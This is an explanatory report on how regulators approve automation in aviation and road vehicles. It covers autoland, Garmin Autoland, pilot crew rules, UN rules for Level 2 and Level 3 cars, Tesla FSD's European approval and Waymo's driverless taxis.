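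The pilots still have to respond if part of the redundant system fails. Above a set "alert height", usually 200 feet or less, they abandon the approach. Below it, they let the system continue, because it is better able to tolerate another failure than they are to take over.

The maker can't avoid this requirement by arguing that thick fog is rare. The FAA says that assessors should usually assign a probability of one to conditions the aircraft is designed for, including the weather for the lowest-visibility landings, which means treating the fog as always present.

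Closing the certification gap for automatic landing was possible because the task is narrow. Radio beams mark the path to a runway of known shape, and controllers keep other traffic clear. Engineers can simulate many thousands of landings with different winds and weights, then check the simulation against flight tests. They don't have to define objects that are hard to specify, such as pedestrians. The Trident airliner's redundant channels were also electrical hardware, whose faults are more likely to be independent than those of separately written programs.

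Proof that the machine could land took the pilots out of the last few seconds of landing, without anyone having to assume that they would save the aircraft if the machine failed. The pilots stayed in the cockpit because landing is a small part of flying an airliner.

### Garmin's emergency Autoland

Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, built Autoland, a system that takes over the rest of the flight if the pilot collapses. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can activate by itself when it detects that the pilot is not responding. It chooses an airport, taking account of weather, fuel and terrain, announces the emergency over the radio, then lands, brakes and stops the engine. It does not need radio beams from the runway.

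The FAA first approved Autoland in May 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine aircraft that one pilot can fly. The approval covers only emergencies, which greatly affects how reliable the landings need to be. If Autoland crashed in one landing out of a hundred, it would be intolerable in daily use, but it would give passengers whose only pilot is unconscious a 99% chance of survival instead of near-certain death. The stricter demands apply the rest of the time, when Autoland must not take control without good reason or prevent a healthy pilot from switching it off.

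Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland activated automatically. It announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated and landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. The operator later said that both pilots had been conscious and had decided to leave the system on because of the mountains, the icing and the unexplained loss of pressure.

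The pilots were on the loop, with the time and authority to stop the landing. One successful landing is very weak statistical evidence. By the reasoning behind the 3/p rule, it excludes only failure rates above 95% at the usual confidence level. Most of the evidence for Autoland still comes from tests done before its approval.

### Why airliners keep two pilots

American airline rules require at least two pilots, however capable the aircraft is. So even if a small aircraft can land without its pilot, these airlines can't fly an airliner with only one.

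Aviation medicine puts a number on what the second pilot contributes, even though the FAA won't put one on crew error in general. Under a common guideline known as the 1% rule, a pilot may fly if the risk of sudden incapacitation is below 1% a year, or about one in a million per hour. The reasoning assumes that a collapse is dangerous only in the most critical tenth of a flight, and that the other pilot fails to take over safely one time in a hundred:

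1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1 billion per hour

With only one pilot, any incapacitation could destroy the aircraft, and the rate of such losses would be a thousand times higher than with two. To offset that increase, an emergency landing system would have to succeed 999 times in a thousand. Under the 3/p rule, demonstrating this would take 3,000 successful landings in a row, which is demanding but feasible. Covering for an incapacitated pilot may therefore be the easier part of the second pilot's job to replace.

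The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the pilot's whole job. The study, which ended in 2025, examined two proposals. In "extended minimum crew operations", two pilots would be on board, but one could rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. In single-pilot operations, one person would fly from departure to arrival. Manufacturers were most interested in the first for long flights, which now often carry a third or fourth pilot so that everyone can rest.

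The study compared having one pilot fly alone during cruise with today's two-pilot operation, and asked whether new equipment and procedures could make them equally safe. It concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate equal safety with current cockpits. The lone pilot might collapse, fall asleep or need the toilet, and nobody would cross-check their actions. A colleague called back from rest might be groggy for several minutes (sleep inertia). Single-pilot operations have the same hazards, and there is no second pilot on board to wake.

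The finding that equal safety could not be shown is close to a certification gap. But several of the hazards are known weaknesses. For example, a cockpit that can't detect whether its only pilot is asleep needs better technology before anyone can certify it. Cross-checking is a clearer example of a gap, because pilots correct each other's slips all the time but report few of them, so nobody knows how many whatever replaces the second pilot would have to catch.

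### Machine learning and cargo flights without a crew

EASA is opening a route for machine learning in stages, using its own three levels, which are unrelated to SAE's. A Level 1 system assists a person. A Level 2 system works in a team with a person, who can take back control. Level 3 covers more independent automation. EASA published guidance for Level 1 in 2021 and extended it to Level 2 in 2024. In November 2025 it proposed more formal specifications for AI trustworthiness, also for Levels 1 and 2.

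EASA's guidance is meant to replace the missing link between written requirements and code. Under what EASA calls "learning assurance", developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data cover them and test the model on data it has not seen. They must also give the user enough explanation to supervise the system. Because EASA is addressing Level 1 and Level 2 systems first, a developer who wants approval soon has a reason to design one of those. This order may determine how much autonomy gets used, although EASA chose it partly because independent systems are harder to assure.

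Some companies are trying to remove the crew from cargo aircraft without relying on that route. In 2023 the FAA accepted a certification plan from Reliable Robotics, a California company that is automating the Cessna Caravan, a small single-engine aircraft. The plan uses existing rules without special exemptions. Late that year the company flew a Caravan with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised. In 2025 it was still working toward certification. Another developer, Xwing, sold its automation business to the air-taxi company Joby in 2024.

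These projects move the pilot to the ground, so the developer must also demonstrate the communication link, the remote pilot's view of the situation and the aircraft's behaviour after losing contact. A successful flight shows that the aircraft can fly, but the FAA needs to know far more before it approves regular service over people's homes.

### Unions, passengers and cost

Pilots' unions campaign hard against smaller crews. Their members' jobs are at stake, but the EASA study found several of the hazards they warn about. The unions' record suggests that they can't keep a crew position forever once an official review favours removing it. Around 1980, American pilots' unions wanted a third crew member, usually a flight engineer, on new airliners. A presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots were safe enough, and Boeing redesigned the 767's cockpit for two. New airliners soon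 stopped carrying flight engineers.

Public trust better explains why passenger flights still have a pilot than why large airliners have two. In a 2017 UBS survey, 54% of people said they were unlikely to take a flight without a pilot, and only 17% said they were likely to. Large cargo airliners also carry two pilots, although they have no passengers to reassure, and passengers on small commercial aircraft already accept a single pilot.

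Cost mostly favors removing pilots. UBS estimated that pilotless aircraft could save the industry about $35 billion a year. Airlines may still decide that redesigning and recertifying an airliner costs too much, and part of that expense is producing safety evidence. The two-pilot law would require a second pilot even if a manufacturer produced excellent evidence. Regulators could change the law, and the EASA study was a step toward deciding whether they should.

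### Which predictions fit aviation

The first prediction was that machines could do more than their approved role allows. Autoland fits this prediction because it can fly and land an aircraft that normally needs a pilot. But a system good enough for an emergency may be far from good enough to use on every flight.

Aviation offers little support for the prediction that missing safety evidence makes deployments bunch just below a threshold. All airliners have two pilots, but a legal minimum would produce that pattern whatever the reason for the minimum. Bunching is clearer among small commuter aircraft. American rules require a second pilot on commercial aircraft with ten or more passenger seats, while smaller ones can often fly with one pilot and an approved autopilot, so some commuter airlines fly nine-seat aircraft. They do this to avoid the cost of a second pilot and of stricter airline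 rules, which is nearly the reverse of adding a person to get a machine approved.

The best-supported prediction is that autonomy rises when an approval route opens. Automatic landing spread through airline fleets once regulators had standards for it, and Autoland soon appeared on other light aircraft after the Piper approval. The technology was maturing at the same time, so the approval routes don't fully explain the spread. But in both cases the makers won approval by showing that the system could complete the landing without the pilot intervening, and the pilot's role in landing then shrank.

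## Why do most automated cars still require a supervising driver?

Carmakers, like the makers of automatic landing systems, have a route to approval for more autonomy. Since 2021, a United Nations regulation has let them win approval for Level 3 cars, whose drivers may look away from the road. Few carmakers have used this route. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both put Level 3 cars on German roads but dropped the feature in early 2026. Nearly all the automated cars that people can buy are still Level 2.

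### What a carmaker must show at each level

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes vehicle rules for Europe and many other countries. Its *UN Regulation No. 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems, and its *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, which is Level 3.

| | Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Regulation 157 (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives | The driver, who must watch throughout | The system, until the driver takes over |
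| Collisions | If the system detects a risk, it must "aim to" avoid a collision or make it less severe | The system must not cause any collision that is foreseeable and preventable |
| Traffic rules | Manoeuvres that the system starts must be designed to follow them | The system must obey them |
| If the driver doesn't respond | Warnings, then a stop | A request to take over, then a stop or other low-risk manoeuvre |
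| Roads | Any that the maker specifies | Only those closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a barrier between directions |
| Top speed | The country's maximum speed limit | 130 km/h |

Regulation 171 reserves the phrase "aim to" for requirements the system may not always be able to meet. Regulation 157 also uses the phrase, but its central duty is stricter and requires the car to "manage all situations including failures".

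Regulation 157 turns part of that duty into formulas. Suppose a slower car cuts in front. The automated car must avoid hitting it whenever the time left before a collision is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs v²/12 metres to lose that speed, a distance it would otherwise close in v/12 seconds. The other 0.35 seconds allow for delay. At a closing speed of 36 km/h (10 m/s), the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The duty applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For situations that the formulas did not cover, the original text, in Lexploria's copy, set the standard at what "a competent and careful human driver" could achieve.

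Both regulations rely on an audit of the maker's documents, tests on tracks and public roads, and reports from cars in use. Neither requires anything like the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, so a regulator can approve a Level 3 car without statistical proof that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. Level 3 is harder because the car has to cope without a driver supervising it, and the maker has to show the authority how it will.

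Level 2 systems rely on the driver to make up for their limitations. Regulation 171 recognizes that a system might not follow every traffic rule in every country, and states that the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this." The system therefore gets safety credit for the driver's involvement, but nobody has to measure what the driver contributes. The manufacturer must also keep the system's errors controllable, taking into account the driver's reaction time, but the regulation sets no thresholds like the 90% and 99% ones that engineers use under ISO 26262.

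### How closely the car must watch its driver

Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor the driver, rather than requiring a measured catch rate. When the driver has looked away for five seconds, the car must warn them to look back at the road. It must escalate the warning within another three seconds, and tell the driver to take over within five more. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin stopping no more than ten seconds after the first escalated warning, or 18 seconds after the driver looked away. At 130 km/h, a car travels 180 metres before the first warning is due and 650 metres before it must begin stopping, though manufacturers may have it warn the driver sooner.

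A look back at the road can count as renewed attention after as little as a fifth of a second. Manufacturers must address repeated short glances, the pattern that fooled the monitoring system in the San Antonio crash, but they choose how. In its introduction to the regulation, UNECE acknowledges that cameras can't tell whether a driver is thinking about the road, and that better systems make drivers more likely to rely on them too much.

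Makers must also report to the authority at least once a year on serious crashes, distance driven, stops made because the driver did not respond, occasions when the system switched itself off, and the share of driving with the speed set above the limit. They do not have to report how often drivers corrected the car, so the authority cannot tell from the required figures what share of the system's mistakes drivers catch.

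### Tesla's letters to California

American carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA steps in afterwards if it finds a defect. Some states add their own rules, which tend to begin above Level 2. California requires a permit to test or sell a car at Level 3 or higher but none for a Level 2 car. Companies with testing permits have had to report their crashes and how often their test drivers took over.

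Tesla was developing City Streets, a feature that steers through town traffic and later became part of Full Self-Driving (FSD). In letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles in late 2020, a Tesla lawyer wrote that the feature was Level 2 and would still be Level 2 in its final release. That December, Elon Musk said publicly that he was confident Tesla would reach Level 5 the following year.

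The promise about the final release mattered because SAE rates a prototype by the level its maker intends, even with a test driver at the wheel. If Tesla had told the state that it was building a car to drive itself, the customers trying early versions could have counted as test drivers, and Tesla would have needed a permit.

This looks like the bunching that a certification gap would produce. But the letters also listed things that City Streets could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather. These are known weaknesses rather than a lack of proof that the system is safe, and a car with them needs a driver whatever the permit rules are. Immature technology was therefore reason enough for Level 2 in 2020. The permit rules gave Tesla a second reason, which would remain as the software improved.

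Chinese companies were open about stopping just short of Level 3. In *SAE J3016 Fifty shades of gray from L2 to L3*, a collection of analysts' views, MacRae and Khan (2023) quote Yu Chengdong of Huawei promising customers an "L2.9999 experience".

### Supervised Full Self-Driving reaches Europe

In Europe, Tesla needed approval before it could sell the same kind of feature. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands after more than 18 months of testing. RDW stressed that a car with the system is "not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately.

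The approval rests partly on Regulation 171 and partly on Article 39, a European exemption for technology that existing rules do not allow. According to Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), such a national approval starts an EU-wide procedure. The applicant has to show that the new technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements, and that testing included over 4,500 track scenarios and 13,000 rides with customers.

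In June, RDW gave more detail in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It had run more than 1,000 tests of its own, used data from 1.8 million kilometres (about 1.1 million miles) of European driving with the system, and compared test cars using FSD with recent Teslas that lacked it. The distance driven is less than the 1.6 million crash-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a system would need to show that it matches human drivers on reported crashes alone. If trained staff drove the test cars, the comparison is also weak evidence about ordinary owners.

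The record since approval is more informative. According to RDW, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with FSD available by June "without any relevant incidents". If "relevant" includes every reported injury crash, that is good evidence, because it is nearly four times the distance needed, at American crash rates, to show that drivers using the system injure people no more often than average. It is only about a twentieth of the distance needed to show the same for deaths. But RDW does not define "relevant", and each car had covered only about 600 kilometres on average. Tesla drivers in the IIHS study drove more than twice that distance with Autopilot on and were still learning how to get around its reminders.

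These kilometres also test the car and driver together, so they bring Tesla no closer to Level 3. RDW credits driver monitoring for much of the system's safety. In April it said this monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance, and in June it said "at least as safe".

Other governments have been less sure. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sweden and France were among the countries with concerns and that speeding had become a main obstacle. Regulation 171, as published in 2024, bars a default setting that holds the car above the speed limit. Germany and Tesla agreed that the car could drive up to 10% over the limit. Tesla also offered to rename the system Tesla Assisted Driving because the German ministry found the old name misleading. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal,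 2026) reports that nearly a dozen countries had followed the Dutch with national approvals by late November. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) also gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote on EU-wide approval.

The evidence is in dispute. Stan reports that experts who examined Tesla's study for Reuters said it did not support the claim that the system saves lives. In a letter to transport ministers, ETSC points out that independent research has found no safety benefit from this kind of assistance beyond the crash-avoidance equipment that EU law already requires. RDW responds that it checked Tesla's data and statistics independently, but that commercial confidentiality limits what it can publish, so outsiders can't repeat the check.

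FSD also shows how much a Level 2 system can do. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) argues that the system appears to go beyond even the next set of amendments to Regulation 171. The regulation has also been loosening. The 2024 text required a reminder within ten seconds of a driver letting go of the wheel, and left its section on hands-off driving blank. Later changes allowed hands-off systems on motorways, and a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would allow hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. Each step lets the car do more of the driving without changing the driver's formal duty.

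### The retreat from Level 3

While Level 2 was expanding, three carmakers gave up on Level 3, at least for now.

In early 2025, Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, unveiled AutoDrive, a system designed for speeds up to 60 km/h. It shelved the system within the year. According to S&P Global, the company's reasons were high cost, the complexity of validation and limited consumer interest.

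Mercedes was the first to sell a Level 3 system in Germany, where it launched Drive Pilot in 2022. The system originally worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, which rose to 95 km/h at the end of 2024. In the United States, it was the only Level 3 system that drivers could buy. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that it worked there only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph. Owners paid for the hardware plus $2,500 a year. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the new S-Class in early 2026. A spokesperson said the company did not want to offer a system without much benefit to customers. Mercedes had also ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

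BMW followed within weeks, dropping Personal Pilot L3, which it had launched only in Germany in March 2024. According to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, drivers could answer emails or watch videos in slow motorway traffic, even in the dark. BMW's reasons for dropping it were limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*.

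BMW's replacement is a Level 2 system first sold in the electric iX3. Comparing it with the system it replaced makes customers' lack of interest easy to understand.

| | Personal Pilot L3 | Motorway Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 3 | 2 |
| Top speed | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Where drivers can use it | Germany | 60 countries |
| Price | €6,000 | €1,450, including a city-driving assistant |
| Driver's eyes | May leave the road | Must stay on the road |

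electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* gives the country and price figures for the Level 2 system. It costs about a quarter as much as the Level 3 system, works at more than twice the speed and is available in dozens more countries, but the driver has to watch the road.

### Did the burden of proof make Level 3 unsellable?

The companies mostly blame cost and weak demand, which are alternatives to the certification gap as an explanation. But demand was weak partly because the systems did so little. If that was because nobody could prove they were safe in more conditions, the certification gap helped cause the weak demand.

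Regulation 157 originally limited Level 3 to 60 km/h. The limit rose to 130 km/h in January 2023, yet BMW launched at 60 km/h more than a year later, so the legal maximum was no longer what held it back. Above 60 km/h, the regulation requires the car to be able to change lanes by itself when it has to stop in an emergency. The car must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from its top operating speed. With braking at 6 m/s², the stopping distance is v²/12 (with v in m/s), which comes to 23 metres at 60 km/h, 58 metres at 95 km/h and 109 metres at 130 km/h. At 130 km/h the car must therefore recognise an obstacle almost five times as far away as at 60 km/h, before any allowance for delay or a wet road.

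Increasing the detection range that counts under the regulation takes both better sensors and proof, because the regulation counts only the distance at which the system can "reliably" recognise an object. Mercedes said that cars already on the road could increase their automated driving speed from 60 to 95 km/h with a software update and no new parts, once the German authority had approved it, which suggests that hardware was not always the limit. Mercedes probably spent the intervening years both improving the software and assembling the evidence, though this is hard to tell from outside.

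Where drivers could use Level 3 systems depended more clearly on permission. S&P Global notes that each country must write the higher-speed Level 3 rules into its own law, and that only a few, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have done so. A driver who crossed from Germany into France would have had to start watching the road again. This is a problem of approval rather than verification, because the car is no harder to test in France than in Germany.

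It is harder to tell how much of the price comes from validation. BMW's €6,000 covered lidar, radar, a live map and a powerful computer, plus whatever BMW spent on validation, and electrive emphasises the lidar. Stellantis is the only one of the three whose reported reasons mention validation directly.

The strongest evidence against certification as the main cause comes from the United States. No federal authority had to approve Drive Pilot, and a carmaker could have offered Level 3 in states such as Florida, which requires no permit even for driverless cars. If missing approval were the chief obstacle, Level 3 should have done better in the United States than in Europe. It did worse, with one carmaker selling it in two states for use at traffic-jam speeds.

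Liability is a better explanation for both continents. S&P Global treats it as the main reason the two levels have diverged, because the manufacturer is responsible for the car while a Level 3 system is driving. The law is less clear-cut than that. Tawhid Khan, an analyst in the 2023 collection, notes that Mercedes accepted responsibility for failures of Drive Pilot but not for a driver who neglected their "duty of care", and it was unclear what that duty was. Jeremy Carlson, another analyst there, had heard from carmakers that many already had Level 3 systems they could deploy at up to 130 km/h, and that some were holding them back until regulators settled who was liable. If they were right, the technology was ahead of the products, but the claim comes from private conversations with companies that had reason to sound capable.

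Carlson also raises a problem that paperwork would not solve. Research on people taking over from automation suggests there may be no reasonable amount of time in which a driver can be relied on to take control and do the right thing. Level 3 depends on that handover in a way that Levels 2 and 4 do not. Carlson sees this as essentially why so many carmakers settled on advanced Level 2.

The need to prove safety therefore seems to have been one of several obstacles to Level 3. It helped keep these systems limited to low speeds and certain places, and systems with those limits did not sell. But even with perfect evidence of safety, BMW would still have faced expensive sensors, unsettled liability and laws that differ between countries.

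These retreats may all be temporary. The Mercedes spokesperson expected a more useful system in two or three years. BMW's head of development said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would return if it found a viable business model, according to S&P Global. General Motors has announced an eyes-off system for 2028. If cheaper lidar brings these cars back while the rules stay the same, cost will look like a better explanation for their absence than the rules.

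### China tightens one level and opens the other

In December 2025, China's industry ministry issued its first permits for Level 3 cars, covering two models. One, from Changan, could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing. The other, from BAIC's Arcfox brand, could do so at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. Designated operators ran both cars in trials, so private buyers still could not get the feature.

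China's Level 2 rules are stricter than those in the West. Drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, as MacRae and Khan noted in 2023. In March 2025, a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance crashed, killing three people. The industry ministry then told carmakers not to advertise such systems as autonomous driving, and later proposed a mandatory safety standard for Level 2. That standard should weaken the incentive to stop at "L2.9999", because carmakers would have to prove more about supervised systems too. Even so, the first Level 3 permits limited cars to low speeds and a few roads, much as in Germany.

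### What American investigators found

A Level 2 driver is supposed to catch the car's mistakes. The fullest official record of whether drivers do so concerns Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of Teslas hit emergency vehicles that had stopped on the road. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. A software update made driver warnings more prominent and suspended Autosteer, the steering function, for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but carried out the recall.

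NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after identifying 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, which would have given an attentive driver time to brake. In 19 of those, it was visible for ten seconds or more. The agency described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

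Because the agency studied crashes, it saw the failures that drivers missed and almost none of those they caught. Its findings can't tell us how often drivers catch failures, but they do show that some drivers had the information, time and authority to act, and lacked only attention.

The recall may not have fixed this. On the day NHTSA closed the case, it opened another to examine whether the update worked, because cars that had received it were still crashing. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. In June 2026, ETSC told ministers that two federal investigations into FSD were under way, one into cars running red lights and another into the system's failure to warn drivers when its cameras could not see properly. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that in September a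 member of Congress asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after footage emerged of the 43 drivers asleep at the wheel. RDW cautions that the European version of FSD uses different software, so American evidence does not transfer directly.

### Who pays when the driver fails

For years the driver also took most of the blame in court, but a Miami case over a 2019 crash changed that. A Tesla on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had dropped a phone and was reaching for it with a foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

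In August 2025, a federal jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility for the crash to the driver and one-third to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that no car at the time could have prevented the crash and said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

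The driver was plainly at fault, as the jury found, but the jury also accepted that a company can share responsibility when a driver stops supervising. Elish's "moral crumple zone" protects a manufacturer only as long as the driver takes all the blame. If more juries divide the blame, keeping a car at Level 2 will protect its manufacturer less from liability, which will weaken one of the reasons for avoiding Level 3. Tesla has settled other cases before trial. One concerned a woman who died in 2023 after a Tesla using FSD struck her, according to ETSC.

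### Ratings of the safeguards

IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems in March 2024. It looked at whether a system monitors both the driver's eyes and hands, how quickly its warnings escalate, what it does if the driver never responds, and whether it will run with the seat belt undone. IIHS rated no system good. It rated Lexus Teammate acceptable, the systems from General Motors and Nissan marginal, and the other 11 poor, including Tesla's Autopilot and FSD, Ford's BlueCruise, and systems from BMW, Mercedes and Volvo.

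Most of the industry was therefore selling Level 2 cars without the features that might keep a driver attentive, in a country where no approval depended on them. Europe's approach is better in this respect because Regulation 171 requires eye monitoring and escalating warnings. But even a good rating would reflect how the safeguards are designed, not how many errors drivers catch.

### The manufacturers' own numbers

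Carmakers reply with crash statistics. Tesla reported one crash for every 6.69 million miles driven with Autopilot in the second quarter of 2025, compared with one for every 963,000 miles in Teslas driven without it and a national average of one for about every 702,000 miles. Taken at face value, these figures mean a Tesla is about seven times safer with Autopilot than without it.

Most of that difference could come from where people use it. Suppose a driver crashes once in 5 million miles on motorways and once in 800,000 miles elsewhere, and automation has no effect at all. If 95% of the automated miles are on motorways but only 25% of the manual ones, then:

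automated: 0.95/5 + 0.05/0.8 = 0.25 crashes per million miles

manual: 0.25/5 + 0.75/0.8 = 0.99 crashes per million miles

The useless system appears to be four times safer. The comparison with the national average has other problems. Tesla counts crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint, whereas the national figure counts crashes reported to the police, many of them milder. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla.

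General Motors said in October 2025 that customers had driven 700 million miles with Super Cruise, its hands-free Level 2 system, without a single reported crash attributed to it. That claim depends on how crashes are attributed. If the car steers toward a stopped truck and the driver fails to brake, a company can attribute the crash to the driver and not count it against the system. A useful figure would count every serious crash that happened while the system was on or had just switched off, whoever was to blame, and compare it with crashes of similar cars on the same roads.

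## How were driverless taxis approved without a driver?

A taxi with nobody at the wheel has no driver to catch its mistakes or take the blame for them. Even so, a lack of proof that the cars are safer does not always keep a human in the driver's seat. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, before anyone had shown that its cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do. Showing that would have taken at least 275 million miles of driving.

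Waymo reached driverless operation in stages. It tested with a safety driver, then without one in a limited area, and built its own argument that the cars were safe enough. The first stage relies on a person to watch a mostly reliable machine, and the best-known death in automated driving happened during this kind of testing.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to stop the car from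 braking hard at false alarms.

Uber originally put two people in each test car but cut this to one some months before the crash. The investigators concluded that the crash was probably caused by the driver being distracted by a phone. They also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency, and Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing.

In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Another prosecutor charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. Nobody else faced charges, which fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone.

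### What California's agencies checked

California requires more approvals than Arizona did. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether automated cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Waymo received the DMV's first permit for testing without a driver after nearly ten years of testing in the state (Waymo, 2018). In September 2021, the DMV gave Waymo and its rival Cruise permits to charge for their services (California DMV, 2021).

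Even then, Waymo needed the CPUC's permission for each kind of ride. By early 2023, it could charge San Francisco passengers if a safety driver was present, or carry them for free without one. In August 2023, the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour.

| Agency | What it checked | What it did not check |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | The maker's testing, insurance, intended operating conditions and certification that its cars were safe | Whether the cars met any numerical limit on crashes or deaths |
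| CPUC | The DMV permit, the completeness of the application and the plan for protecting passengers | Whether the cars drove safely |
| NHTSA | Nothing about the quality of the driving before launch | It collects crash reports and can seek a recall afterwards |

The CPUC's passenger plan covers matters such as how riders find the right car, how they get help and what happens if someone threatens them. In 2026, a San Diego transit agency objected that stalled Waymos could block its buses and trolleys. CPUC staff replied that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the road (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

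The DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", which the regulations do not define, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out. Officials can therefore approve a car without statistical proof that it is safer than a human driver. At the 2023 vote, CPUC commissioner John Reynolds acknowledged that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers.

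San Francisco wanted the CPUC to wait, and asked for public measures of readiness, limits on fleet growth and a ban on driverless service downtown and at peak hours. Its transport agency, SFMTA, later complained that driverless cars had impeded emergency crews more than 50 times by August 2023, for example by driving over fire hoses, and that the CPUC had still imposed no conditions to prevent this. The city conceded that most of the traffic blockages it had documented did not involve Waymo, but said it lacked the mileage data to tell whether this was because Waymo's cars drove better or because they drove fewer miles.

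Cruise, then owned by General Motors, won the same approval on the same day. Less than two months later, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in late 2024. The same process had approved both Cruise and a company that went on to build a strong safety record.

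### Why regulators could accept so few miles

In April 2026 California tightened its rules. A maker of ordinary-sized cars must now complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and 50,000 without one before it can offer a driverless service. It must also give the DMV a safety case, which outside experts may help review. To expand its service area, it must update the safety case and complete another 25,000 miles, according to the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

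The mileage requirement can screen out only very dangerous cars. At the injury-crash rate that Waymo uses for human drivers in its cities, an average driver would have a 69% chance of completing 100,000 miles without an injury crash. A car with twice that crash rate would still have a 47% chance.

Starting small makes this easier to accept because it limits the total harm, even when nobody knows the rate per mile. A new fleet five times as deadly per mile as American drivers were in 2013 would have about a 5% chance of killing anyone in its first million miles. A regulator can accept that risk, watch what happens, then decide whether to allow more driving. This works only if somebody reports the failures honestly, and the DMV accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology.

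So the second step of the argument, that missing proof prevents approval, did not hold in California. The lack of proof still influenced where Waymo could drive and how fast it could expand. Removing the safety driver after testing is also close to the benign version of the claim, in which a person stays only until there is enough evidence to trust the machine.

### Waymo's own decision to remove the driver

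When Waymo first applied, the state did not require a safety case, so the most demanding review was the company's own. Waymo tests each candidate software release against criteria it sets in advance. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) reports that the criteria cover avoiding incidents, completing trips and obeying traffic rules. For collision avoidance, one comparison is with a model of an unimpaired human who is watching the danger, a higher standard than the average driver.

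Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about human mistakes such as speeding, but a set of crashes caused by people can't include mistakes that only a machine would make, such as the Cruise taxi's attempt to pull over.

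Outsiders can't check how Waymo weighed all this. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) notes that the company has not disclosed its specific requirements for removing safety drivers or published its release documents. However, outsiders can examine what happened after Waymo removed the drivers.

### The crash record

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same areas.

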